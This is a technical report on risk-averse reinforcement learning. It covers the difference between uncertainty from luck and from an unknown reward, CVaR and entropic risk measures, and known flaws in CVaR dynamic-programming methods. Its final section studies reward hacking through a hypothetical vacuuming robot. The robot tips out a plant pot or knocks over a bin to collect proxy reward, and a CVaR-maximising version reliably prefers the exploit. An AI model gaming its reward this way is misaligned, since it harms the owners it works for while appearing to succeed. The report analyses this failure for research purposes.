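# Epistemic and Aleatoric Risk Aversion in Reinforcement Learning

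## What are the two kinds of uncertainty, and what does a risk measure do with each?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a trading program, learns which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives at each step. Standard algorithms maximise the average total reward. Risk-averse algorithms trade some of that average for better results in the bad cases. People want them for work like driving or medicine, where one disaster can outweigh many good results.

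A bad outcome can come from luck or from ignorance. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about outcomes that would remain even if the agent fully knew its environment and the reward function. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true model of the environment or the true reward function, and data can reduce it. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) illustrates the difference with an automated taxi. The taxi starts the day without information about which roads are busy, but this uncertainty is epistemic because the taxi can reduce it by driving on them. Traffic lights and pedestrians cause random delays however long the taxi has driven, so the uncertainty about those delays is aleatoric. The direct route through the city centre is fastest on average, but heavy traffic and a run of red lights occasionally combine to make the journey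 very long.

The taxi's ignorance is about how the world behaves, but an agent can also be ignorant of the reward, meaning what counts as good. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) describes a vacuuming robot that meets a floor pattern it has never seen, and a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road. The examples of good behaviour these machines learned from did not cover such cases, so several answers remain possible about how bad it would be to drive over the pattern or the object. Ignorance about the reward is the main concern here.

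### The decision problem

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function r(s, a), a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return G is the total discounted reward of one episode:

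$$G(\pi, r) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Because the transitions are random, G is random too, even when the policy and the reward function are fixed. Its average is the expected return J. One can compute J from the policy's occupancy u, the expected discounted number of times that the policy visits each state and action:

$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}[G(\pi, r)] = \sum_{s,a} u_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

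The occupancy does not depend on the reward, so a programmer can evaluate one policy under a thousand candidate reward functions by computing the occupancy once and then taking a thousand weighted sums. J is also linear in r, so the average of J across the candidates equals J under their mean reward function. An agent that optimizes only for the average can therefore replace its uncertainty about the reward with that mean and lose nothing, but doing so can be disastrous for a risk-averse agent.

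In a textbook problem, the designer gives the agent the right r. Outside textbooks, the agent has a proxy reward, which may differ from the one people intended, or it has to infer the reward from evidence. Brown and colleagues name two ways to infer it. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer which reward functions would make the demonstrator's behaviour sensible. Inverse reward design treats a reward function that a human wrote as evidence about what the human meant. Either method yields a reward posterior, which assigns each reward hypothesis a probability given the evidence. In practice, the posterior is usually a list of N sampled reward functions, each with weight 1/N. It rarely narrows to one function, since infinitely many reward functions are typically consistent with the same demonstrations.

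### Value at risk, CVaR and entropic risk

A risk measure turns a random quantity X into a single number. The simplest is the mean, and the others in common use give more weight to bad outcomes. Here, higher values of X are better for the agent, and the tail fraction a is the share of worst cases under consideration, so a = 0.05 means the worst 5%.

Value at risk (VaR) is the threshold that marks off this tail:

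$$\mathrm{VaR}_a(X) = \min\{x : P(X \le x) \ge a\}$$

As Brown and colleagues point out, VaR takes no account of how bad things get beyond the threshold, and finding the policy with the best VaR under an uncertain reward is NP-hard, which means that nobody expects an efficient general algorithm. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids both troubles by averaging over the whole tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(X) = \frac{1}{a}\int_0^a \mathrm{VaR}_v(X)\,dv$$

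With a = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as a shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome.

Many papers introduce CVaR as the mean of X given that X is at or below VaR. This shorter definition holds for continuous distributions and can go badly wrong for a finite list of cases, which is what a reward posterior normally is. Take an X that equals 20 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. For a = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of the 10% of cases at −40 and another 10% at 20, so CVaR is −10. VaR, however, is 20, and "X at or below 20" covers every case, so the short definition returns 14, the plain mean. Brown and colleagues therefore use a version that works for any distribution:

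$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(X) = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \sigma - X)\big]\right)$$

With σ = 20 the example gives 20 − 5 × 0.1 × 60 = −10, as it should.

Rigter and colleagues also give an equivalent definition of CVaR as the lowest expected value of X that someone could produce by shifting the probabilities, if no outcome may become more than 1/a times as likely as before. A tail fraction of 0.1 allows a tenfold increase, which is just enough to turn a 10% chance of disaster into a certainty.

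Notation varies between papers, which makes their results easy to misread when compared. For the worst 5%, Rigter and colleagues write the tail fraction itself, 0.05, while Brown and colleagues write α = 0.95, as do *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and much of the literature. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) measure losses instead of rewards, so the bad tail is the upper one and lower values are better. Figures from such papers have been converted for this report.

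The entropic risk measure has no cut-off:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big]$$

The entropic risk measure is risk-averse when β is negative, because the exponential then grows very large for bad outcomes. When β is close to zero, the measure is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) quotes this expansion from earlier work. The X above has mean 14 and variance 324. Its entropic value is 12.1 with β = −0.01 and −1.4 with β = −0.05.

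In any of these formulas, X can be the return, which varies with luck, or the expected return, which varies with the hypothesis. An agent's ignorance does not determine which one to use. In *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026), for example, the learner does not know the transition probabilities, but the objective is still the entropic risk of the return, which measures risk from luck.

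### Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion

Economists studied the same choice long before reinforcement learning researchers did. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns, one with exactly 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A correct bet on the colour of one ball wins 100 dollars. Most people he asked did not mind which colour they bet on, but preferred to draw from the known urn whether they bet on red or black. No assignment of probabilities fits those answers, because the preference when betting on red implies that red is more likely in the known urn, while the preference when betting on black implies that it is less likely there. Ordinary risk aversion does not explain the answers either, because the prizes are the same and anyone who treats the two colours as equally likely has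 an even chance with both urns. People disliked having poor information about the chances, which Ellsberg called ambiguity. His evidence was informal, consisting of answers to hypothetical questions, but he cited a nearly identical experiment by Chipman with similar results. Leonard Savage was among those who kept these preferences on reflection, even though they violate his own axioms of rational choice, while Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu sided with the axioms.

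Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, gave each attitude a function of its own. Suppose that a person considers several probability laws q possible and gives them weights μ. The value of an option f is then

$$V(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_{q}[u(f)]\big)\Big]$$

The inner average is the expected utility of f under one law. The outer average is taken over the laws, after the function φ has transformed each expected utility. A concave u, one that flattens as payoffs rise, expresses risk aversion, a dislike of spread in the outcomes when the chances are known. A concave φ expresses ambiguity aversion, a dislike of spread in the expected utilities from one law to the next. If φ is a straight line, the two layers merge into one averaged law and the person behaves as Savage's axioms require. As ambiguity aversion grows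 without limit, the rule approaches judging each option by the law that gives it the lowest expected utility. In an earlier version of the paper, Klibanoff and colleagues defend treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently by arguing that a person's best guess of 20% that a particular expert is the best informed is less firm information than the printed odds of a lottery, and that somebody may reasonably want to be more careful with it.

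In reinforcement learning, a reward hypothesis replaces each law and the posterior replaces μ. With u linear and φ concave, the result is epistemic risk aversion. If φ is exponential, V(f) ranks policies in the same order as the entropic risk of their expected returns, which is the objective of Eriksson and Dimitrakakis. CVaR across hypotheses has the same two-layer structure but does not fit the formula exactly, because its threshold σ depends on the policy, whereas φ is fixed. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) uses the economists' term for its "ambiguity-averse" decision processes, which apply a risk measure to the expected return as the transition probabilities vary, with the rewards known. In that paper, "random return" means an average over episodes that is random only because the transition probabilities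 are.

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give axioms for the smooth model and study the special case in which the decision-maker believes that enough data would reveal the true law. This assumption from economics is reasonable for traffic on city roads but doubtful for rewards, where more demonstrations of the same kind can fail to rule out many hypotheses. Not everyone accepts that the hypotheses should have weights. Löhr and colleagues represent epistemic uncertainty by a credal set, a set of plausible distributions with no probabilities attached. They take the worst case over this set and use CVaR to handle the spread of outcomes, and they argue that neither is sufficient without the other.

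### One choice under four objectives

A small example fully separates the possible objectives. An agent chooses one of three actions, and then the episode ends. The agent has two reward hypotheses, H1 with probability 0.9 and H2 with probability 0.1. The first action, the lottery, is a gamble whose odds and prizes everybody agrees on. The second, the shortcut, crosses a kind of ground that no demonstrator crossed. Crossing it is harmless if H1 is true and very harmful if H2 is true. The third, the safe action, takes a longer route.

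| Action | Return if H1 is true (0.9) | Return if H2 is true (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 20 with chance 0.9, −40 with chance 0.1 | 20 with chance 0.9, −40 with chance 0.1 |
| Shortcut | 20 for certain | −40 for certain |
| Safe action | 10 for certain | 10 for certain |

Write R for the unknown reward function, with its posterior probabilities, and r̄ for the mean reward function. With a tail fraction of 0.1 the four objectives give these scores:

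| Objective | What it maximises | Lottery | Shortcut | Safe action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | mean of J(π, R) | 14 | 14 | 10 | lottery or shortcut |
| Aleatoric CVaR | CVaR of G(π, r̄) | −40 | 14 | 10 | shortcut |
| Epistemic CVaR | CVaR of J(π, R) | 14 | −40 | 10 | lottery |
| Joint CVaR | CVaR of G(π, R) | −40 | −40 | 10 | safe action |

The lottery and the shortcut both have a risk-neutral score of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40 = 14, though the 0.1 is a chance of bad luck in the lottery and a degree of belief in the shortcut.

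Aleatoric CVaR uses a single reward function, here the mean across the hypotheses. The hypotheses agree about the lottery, so averaging doesn't change it, and its worst tenth is still −40. The shortcut is worth 20 or −40 depending on which hypothesis is true, and averaging turns this into a certain 14. The agent therefore takes the shortcut as if it carried no risk, although there is a one in ten chance that the shortcut does serious harm.

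Epistemic CVaR averages over luck first. The lottery is then worth 14 under either hypothesis, so uncertainty about the reward does not affect its value. The shortcut is worth 20 or −40 depending on the hypothesis, and its worst tenth is −40. The agent therefore chooses the lottery, knowing that it will lose 40 one time in ten.

Joint CVaR is computed over every combination of hypothesis and luck. Across these combinations, the lottery and the shortcut have the same distribution, 20 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. Benyamine and colleagues call a risk measure law-invariant if it depends only on the distribution of X. CVaR, VaR and entropic risk are all law-invariant, so when applied to the joint return, each gives the shortcut and the lottery the same value. An agent that is more averse to one source of uncertainty than the other needs a separate layer for each. A nested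 measure, for example, applies one risk measure to the outcomes within each hypothesis and a second across the hypotheses.

An objective's label does not always show which of these it is. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis present a criterion that averages the utility of the return over all models, and they describe it as sensitive only to the randomness within the models. Under their formula, the lottery and the shortcut would both score 0.9 U(20) + 0.1 U(−40), so the criterion is joint in the terms used here.

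The pattern does not depend on using 0.1. For any tail fraction a from 0.1 to 1, the CVaR of the gamble is 20 − 6/a. This is below 14 unless a is 1, so any aleatoric caution makes the agent choose the shortcut, and any epistemic caution makes it choose the lottery. Under the joint objective, the agent chooses the safe action when a is below 0.6. Above 0.6, the gamble is worth more than 10, and the lottery and shortcut tie for best again. Entropic risk gives similar results. The joint value of the gamble is 12.1 at β = −0.01, which beats the safe action, and −1.4 at β = −0.05, which does not.

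Repeating the choice shows why someone might care about the difference even though the joint distributions match. Suppose an episode consists of 100 such choices, without discounting, and the agent never observes the true reward along the way. A hundred lotteries bring 1,400 on average, and the good and bad draws largely cancel, so even the worst tenth of episodes averages about 1,070. The safe action brings 1,000, so joint CVaR now selects the lottery. A hundred shortcuts bring 2,000 if H1 is true and −4,000 if H2 is true, and H2 still has a one-in-ten probability. Benyamine and colleagues make a corresponding distinction for transition probabilities, between "static" ones, which are fixed once, and "resampled" ones, which are drawn afresh at every step. The reward function that people intend is normally static, and a mistake about it repeats at every step until something corrects it. This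 all assumes that the agent can tell which part of the spread is luck and which is ignorance, which a learner has to infer from data and can get wrong.

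## How do algorithms avoid bad luck when the reward is taken as known?

An agent that is cautious only about luck needs one reward function, one environment and a risk measure for the return G. The measure is hard to apply because the agent makes many decisions in a row. An ordinary algorithm can work backwards from later states to earlier ones because expected values combine from one step to the next, but CVaR does not combine this way. Researchers have proposed several solutions, including one that many papers adopted before others showed it was wrong.

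### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Most value-based algorithms store one number for each state s and action b, the expected return after taking b in s. (The letter b stands for an action here, because a is the tail fraction.) A gamble and a sure payment with the same average get the same number, so the agent has no way to prefer the sure payment. Distributional reinforcement learning stores a probability distribution over returns, Z(s, b), which obeys the distributional Bellman equation:

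$$Z(s,b) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma\, Z(S', B')$$

R is the reward for the step, S' is the random next state and B' is the policy's action there. D means the two sides have the same distribution. To learn Z, the agent takes action b in state s, observes a reward r and a next state s', and looks up its current distribution for s'. It multiplies every possible return in that distribution by γ, adds r, and moves Z(s, b) slightly towards the result. Over many visits, each next state contributes in proportion to its probability. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) cites a proof by Bellemare and colleagues that, for a fixed policy, each full update shrinks the distance to the true distribution by a factor of γ.

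A program cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so it needs an approximation. In a categorical representation, the algorithm learns a probability for each return on a fixed grid, say 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. If an update shifts a value to 90, which is not on the grid, the algorithm moves 60% of that value's probability to 100 and 40% to 75, which keeps the mean at 90. The designer has to guess the range of returns beforehand, and the splitting blurs the distribution slightly.

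A quantile representation fixes the probabilities and learns the corresponding returns. With ten values, each represents a tenth of episodes, and the lowest estimates the return that 5% of episodes fall below. To learn this lowest value, the algorithm lowers its estimate 19 times as much after a sampled return below it as it raises the estimate after one above it. These changes cancel out on average when 5% of the samples lie below the estimate.

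CVaR is then easy to compute as the average of the lowest quantile values, for example the two lowest of ten when the tail fraction is 0.2. Dabney and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a risk-averse agent could choose the action whose distribution has the highest CVaR, leaving the rest of the algorithm almost unchanged. The spread in Z normally describes only luck. In *SENTINEL* (2021), Eriksson, Basu and colleagues note that distributional methods do not usually model the agent's ignorance, so they add an ensemble of networks to do so.

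### Static and dynamic risk

Picking the CVaR-greedy action in every state sounds as though it should maximise the CVaR of the return, but often it does not. To see why, it helps to separate two objectives. Static risk applies the measure once, to the total return of the episode. Dynamic risk applies it at every step, to the reward plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state:

$$D(s,b) = \mathrm{CVaR}_a\big(R + \gamma \max_{b'} D(S', b')\big)$$

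Some papers call dynamic risk "nested risk", but the nesting is over time steps, not reward hypotheses. According to *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024), dynamic risk keeps an agent's later choices consistent with its earlier ones and has a Bellman equation, while static risk is easier to interpret. For example, static CVaR is the average return over a fixed share of the worst episodes, but dynamic CVaR generally is not.

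Lim and Malik constructed small decision problems in which the objectives lead to different choices. Here are two of them with numbers filled in. In both, an attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.7 and earns 100 if it succeeds. There is no discounting, and the tail fraction is 0.2. In the first problem, the agent chooses at the start between taking a sure 5 and committing to a first attempt and, if that fails, a second. In the second problem, the agent must make the first attempt and, if that fails, chooses between a sure 5 and another attempt.

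| Rule | Choice made at the start | Choice made after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | two attempts | second attempt |
| Dynamic CVaR | sure 5 | sure 5 |
| CVaR-greedy | two attempts | sure 5 |

Two attempts both fail with probability 0.09, so the worst 20% of episodes consists of the 9% that return 0 and another 11% that return 100, which gives a static CVaR of 55. This holds in both problems, so an agent maximising static CVaR always makes the second attempt. Under dynamic CVaR, a single attempt has a value of 0, because it fails 30% of the time and the measure covers only the worst 20% of outcomes. Applying the measure again at the first step also gives 0, so the agent prefers the 5. Lim and Malik also give a case in which dynamic CVaR is too optimistic.

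The greedy agent judges the two attempts correctly at the start, when it uses the distribution of the whole return. After a failure, it uses only the worst 20% of the outcomes still possible. These are all failures, so it takes the 5. Its return is then 5 in 30% of episodes and 100 in the rest, which gives a static CVaR of 5, although 55 was possible. The greedy rule agrees with static CVaR in the first problem and with dynamic CVaR in the second, so in general it maximises neither.

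The tail fraction is wrong. Only 30% of episodes reach the choice after a failure, and the worst 20% of all episodes amount to two-thirds of those. At a tail fraction of 2/3, the second attempt has a CVaR of 55, well above the 5.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points to another weakness of the greedy rule. The learned distributions describe the policy that produced them, so they become incorrect once the agent changes its later actions. In the paper's maze test, a quantile-based agent that used CVaR only to choose actions after training averaged a return of −32 overall and −39 in the worst 5% of episodes. Using CVaR in training as well raised the worst-5% average to −32 and left the overall average unchanged.

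### Carrying the tail fraction along

If the tail fraction has to change along the way, the agent can carry it as part of its state. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, built an algorithm on this idea, starting from a decomposition of CVaR by Pflug and Pichler. Their state is a pair (s, y), where y is the tail fraction that applies to the rest of the episode. They wrote the method for costs. For rewards, the Bellman equation is

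$$V(s,y) = \max_b\Big[r(s,b) + \gamma \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,b)\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s',\, y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big]$$

The factors ξ(s') raise or lower the probabilities of the next states. Minimising over these factors shifts probability towards bad next states, but no factor can exceed 1/y, as in the worst-case definition of CVaR. If a next state's probability was multiplied by ξ, the tail fraction used from that state onwards is yξ. Rigter and colleagues describe y as tracking an adversary's budget, since a larger y leaves less room for further distortion.

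The first step of the second problem shows how the equation works. The tail fraction y starts at 0.2, so no factor ξ may exceed 5. The next state is success, with probability 0.7 and value 100, or failure, with probability 0.3. A factor of 10/3 on failure and 0 on success makes failure certain and raises the tail fraction to 0.2 × 10/3 = 2/3. At that fraction, the second attempt has a CVaR of 55, as before, so the agent prefers it to the option worth 5. The value at the start is therefore 1 × 55 = 55. No other choice of ξ gives a lower value, so the equation recovers the static optimum in this problem.

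Because y is continuous, Chow and colleagues computed V at a limited number of points and interpolated between them. They planned paths on grids with thousands of states, and they claimed that one run found the optimal policy for every tail fraction. Many later papers built on the method.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) disproved the optimality claim in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, using a one-step counterexample with a tail fraction of 0.5. An episode begins in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1 the agent can accept 0, or gamble and get −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. If it accepts 0, the worst half of all episodes averages 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of episodes that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, which average −14.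 The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

The error comes from swapping a maximum and a minimum. In the true problem, the agent's action is fixed before the worst ξ is found for it, whereas the recursion lets the agent choose a different action in state 1 for every ξ. When ξ moves nearly all the probability to state 1, the tail fraction there is close to 1 and the gamble is better, since its mean is 40. When ξ moves less probability there, accepting 0 is better. The minimising ξ leaves a tail fraction of 0.6 in state 1, and at that fraction both actions have a CVaR of 0. The recursion therefore treats them as equally good, although one is worth 0 for the whole problem and the other −14.

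A finer grid for y does not fix the problem. The decomposition holds for evaluating a fixed policy that ignores y, which Hau and colleagues suspect is why nobody noticed the error. VaR has a similar decomposition that also works for choosing policies, because its formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, and swapping the order of two maxima does not change the result. The papers whose optimality claims Hau and colleagues reject include the one by Rigter and colleagues, which had extended the recursion to unknown transition probabilities.

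Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that the recursion can overestimate the true CVaR of a policy that depends on y, but never underestimate it. Searching for the highest value therefore favours policies whose CVaR is overestimated. They also found a small decision problem in which starting tail fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with the same y of 0.5, but each requires a different action there, so no policy on pairs (s, y) can be optimal for all three. They recommend training a separate policy for each tail fraction of interest.

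### Carrying the accumulated reward along

An older method by Bäuerle and Ott (2011) does not have this flaw. It uses the threshold form of CVaR, so that the problem becomes

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \max_{\pi}\ \Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \sigma - G)\big]\Big)$$

For a fixed σ, the agent only has to minimise the expected amount by which the return falls below σ. This is an ordinary expected value, so standard algorithms can minimise it if the state includes the return still needed to reach σ. After a reward r, this threshold changes from σ to (σ − r)/γ.

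If σ = 100 in the example with the choice after a failure, accepting the 5 leaves a shortfall of 95 and a second attempt leaves an average shortfall of 30, so the agent tries again. The formula gives this policy a score of 100 − 5 × 0.09 × 100 = 55. If σ = 5, the sure payment leaves no shortfall, so the agent takes it and scores 5. The result therefore depends on the outer search over σ. Lim and Malik describe a procedure that alternates between finding the best policy for the current σ and resetting σ to the a-quantile of that policy's return. If the procedure starts at σ = 5 in this example, it stays there.

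The running threshold also explains why a policy that optimises static CVaR may need to remember the past. An agent that has already collected a lot of reward can take risks that would be unwise for one that is behind. Returns above σ all count the same, so policies that differ only in their good outcomes can have the same CVaR. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) showed that several policies can share the best CVaR and developed an algorithm that picks the one with the highest expected return.

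For years researchers considered the method impractical because accumulated reward is continuous and can be unbounded, which was part of the appeal of Chow's y. The method also gives a poor learning signal, since the agent finds out its shortfall only when the episode ends. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that, in the infinite-horizon case, the only bounded solution to the old Bellman equation is zero everywhere. Practical algorithms look for a solution among bounded functions, so the only one available to them is useless for choosing actions.

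Their remedy is to pay the agent at every step for reducing the shortfall. Let z be the accumulated reward minus the target, so that z starts at −σ. The reward for a step is

$$\tilde r = \max(0, -z) - \max(0, -(z + r))$$

If the agent is 100 short and receives 30, the new reward is 30. If it is 20 short and receives 50, the new reward is 20, because only 20 of the 50 reduces the shortfall. The new Bellman equation has a unique bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting point. The tail fraction is used only at the end, to choose the starting threshold, so one table of values works for all tail fractions. Godbout and Durand's impossibility result does not apply, because it concerns policies that track y. Muni and colleagues still have to divide z into a grid, and they prove bounds on the resulting error. Their experiments support the theory, but the grid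 limits the algorithms to problems small enough for a table.

Other recent work combines accumulated reward with distributional learning. Lim and Malik kept a single distribution for each state and action and chose actions by their expected shortfall below a running threshold. Given the right distributions, this method finds an optimal policy whenever one exists that needs only the current state, but whether learning converges to those distributions remained an open question. Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, stored a distribution for each combination of state, action and accumulated reward, which they call stock. They proved performance bounds for a broad class of objectives that includes CVaR. They also built a neural-network agent on the quantile representation and tested it in small grid worlds and the Atari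 game Pong, where one trained agent could aim for different specific scores. This shows that a network can learn to use the extra variable, but aiming for a Pong score is quite different from avoiding rare disasters.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains why the state should include the stock. A static risk measure applies to the distribution of returns as seen from the first step, so an agent deciding later needs to know how its action will affect that original distribution. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) uses distributional learning for static spectral risk measures, which generalise CVaR by weighting parts of the distribution differently. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the augmented state with rewards learned from human feedback. For fixed reward parameters, its objective is the static CVaR of the return over trajectories, and backward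 induction finds an optimal deterministic policy. Methods for static CVaR now usually track accumulated reward, and much of the remaining work aims to make this efficient.

### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods avoid the Bellman equation. They run a policy, estimate how small changes to its parameters would affect the objective, and adjust the parameters accordingly. For static CVaR, the agent collects N episodes, estimates the a-quantile q of their returns, and uses only the episodes at or below it:

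$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_a \approx \frac{1}{aN}\sum_{i:\,G_i \le q} (G_i - q)\,\nabla \log p_\pi(\tau_i)$$

Here p(τ) is the probability of episode τ under the policy. Since G − q is negative or zero, each update makes the worst episodes less likely. With a tail fraction of 0.05, however, 95 of every 100 episodes are used only to estimate q. Muni and colleagues list this inefficiency among the method's known problems, together with "blindness to success": if the agent occasionally discovers a good strategy, the update excludes those episodes because they fall outside the tail.

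*Return Capping* (2025) reduces the waste by keeping the good episodes in training but capping each episode's return G at σ. The capped return, min(G, σ), equals σ minus the shortfall below σ, so maximising the average capped return is the same as minimising the average shortfall. If σ is set at the right level, capping does not change the best policy. The paper also adds the sum of past rewards to the state. According to Muni and colleagues, most CVaR gradient methods leave this sum out and search only among policies that depend on the current state, which may not include the best one.

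### Risk-averse imitation

Some algorithms apply the same caution to a reward that they learn from demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) trains two networks against each other. A discriminator D estimates the probability that a state s and action b came from the agent rather than the expert. The agent's reward is −log D(s, b), which is higher when D gives a lower probability that the behaviour came from the agent. The sum of these rewards over an episode is the learned return, G_D.

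GAIL maximises an average, which can hide rare failures. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, noticed that GAIL agents often had heavier tails of bad episodes than the experts they imitated. RAIL (risk-averse imitation learning) therefore adds a CVaR term to the GAIL loss L:

$$\min_\pi \max_D\ \ L(\pi, D) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_a\big(G_D(\pi)\big)$$

The paper states this in terms of trajectory costs, which are the negatives of the learned returns. The weight λ sets how much the tail matters relative to ordinary imitation. In training, RAIL runs the policy, scores each episode with the current discriminator, updates the CVaR threshold, and then adjusts the discriminator and the policy. The paper reports thinner tails for RAIL than for GAIL. A single discriminator scores all the episodes, so the tail contains those with the lowest returns under that one reward function. The CVaR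 does not account for other reward functions that would explain the demonstrations equally well.

RAIL improves the agent's tail without asking how cautious the expert was. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, made the comparison with the expert explicit. Their method, RS-GAIL, combines the mean and the CVaR into one score ρ and minimises the expert's advantage in that score under the learned reward function f that makes the advantage largest:

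$$\min_\pi \max_f\ \ \rho\big(G_f(\pi_E)\big) - \rho\big(G_f(\pi)\big), \qquad \rho(X) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_a(X)}{1+\lambda}$$

Here π_E is the expert's policy. An agent that matches the expert's average return but has more bad episodes has not yet met the target. If the expert gave up some average return to avoid disasters, the agent learns to do the same. But the agent is only trained to be as cautious as the expert, so a careless driver's demonstrations would set a low standard for the worst episodes.

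## Why does caution about outcomes not protect against a wrong reward?

RAIL and RS-GAIL identify the worst episodes using a reward function they learned, and the other algorithms use one that a designer supplied. None of them checks whether its reward function is right. If the function rates a harmful episode highly, that episode never enters the tail, and the agent is cautious about other episodes instead. In some cases the caution itself leads the agent to do harm. Viewing CVaR as a contest with an adversary helps explain why.

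### What the adversary can change

For a policy whose episodes τ have probabilities p(τ) and proxy returns Ĝ(τ), the worst-case definition of CVaR, known as its dual form, is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(\hat G) = \min_{\xi} \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\xi(\tau)\,\hat G(\tau), \qquad 0 \le \xi(\tau) \le \frac{1}{a}, \qquad \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\xi(\tau) = 1$$

An imaginary adversary chooses the factors ξ. It does best by multiplying the probabilities of the lowest-scoring episodes by 1/a until the new probabilities add up to 1, and giving every other episode a factor of 0. With a tail fraction of a = 0.2, it can make an episode up to five times as likely or remove it. It cannot change the episode's score, Ĝ(τ).

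Now let G\* be the true return and e = Ĝ − G\* the amount by which the proxy overrates an episode. If the proxy overrates every episode of a policy by the same amount c, every choice of factors gives a total that is c too high, because the new probabilities still sum to 1. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(\hat G) = \mathrm{CVaR}_a(G^*) + c$$

for every tail fraction, so the whole error passes into the objective. If the error varies from episode to episode, let ξ̂ be the factors that minimise the proxy return. The same factors applied to the true returns give at least CVaR(G\*), since that is a minimum over all permitted factors. It follows that

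$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(\hat G) - \mathrm{CVaR}_a(G^*) \ \ge\ \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\hat\xi(\tau)\,e(\tau)$$

The agent overestimates its true CVaR by at least the average error in the episodes with the lowest proxy returns. More caution doesn't fix this. As the tail fraction a approaches 0, the agent's estimate of CVaR approaches the lowest proxy return that the policy can produce, so a policy that earns a high proxy return in every episode looks good at any tail fraction.

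### A reliable exploit and an unreliable one

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as occurring when the proxy reward for some state and action far exceeds the true reward. An agent that maximises the proxy may then settle on an exploit, a policy that scores well because of the error but performs badly under the true reward. Brown and colleagues mention a vacuuming robot that learns that picking up dirt is good and then makes messes to clean up.

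Suppose such a robot's proxy return is the amount of dirt it collects in a day. Cleaning the house yields 80 on most days and 20 on the one day in five when there is little dirt. The robot can also tip out a plant pot and vacuum up the soil, which yields 50 every time, or knock over the kitchen bin, which yields 100 when the bin is full and 0 on the one day in five when it is empty. The proxy equals the true value for cleaning, but the owners would put the true value of either exploit at −50 on average.

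| Policy | Proxy return | Proxy mean | Proxy CVaR (tail fraction 0.2) | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the house | 80 with chance 0.8, 20 with chance 0.2 | 68 | 20 | 68 |
| Tip out the pot | 50 for certain | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Knock over the bin | 100 with chance 0.8, 0 with chance 0.2 | 80 | 0 | −50 |

In the first example, a robot can clean or tip out the pot. A risk-neutral robot cleans, because cleaning returns 68 on average and tipping out the pot returns 50. For a robot that maximises CVaR, the adversary multiplies the 20% chance of a quiet day by five, which makes a return of 20 from cleaning certain. The adversary can't lower the return from tipping out the pot, because every outcome scores 50. The risk-averse robot therefore tips out the pot, which leaves the owners worse off by an average of 118 a day than if it had cleaned.

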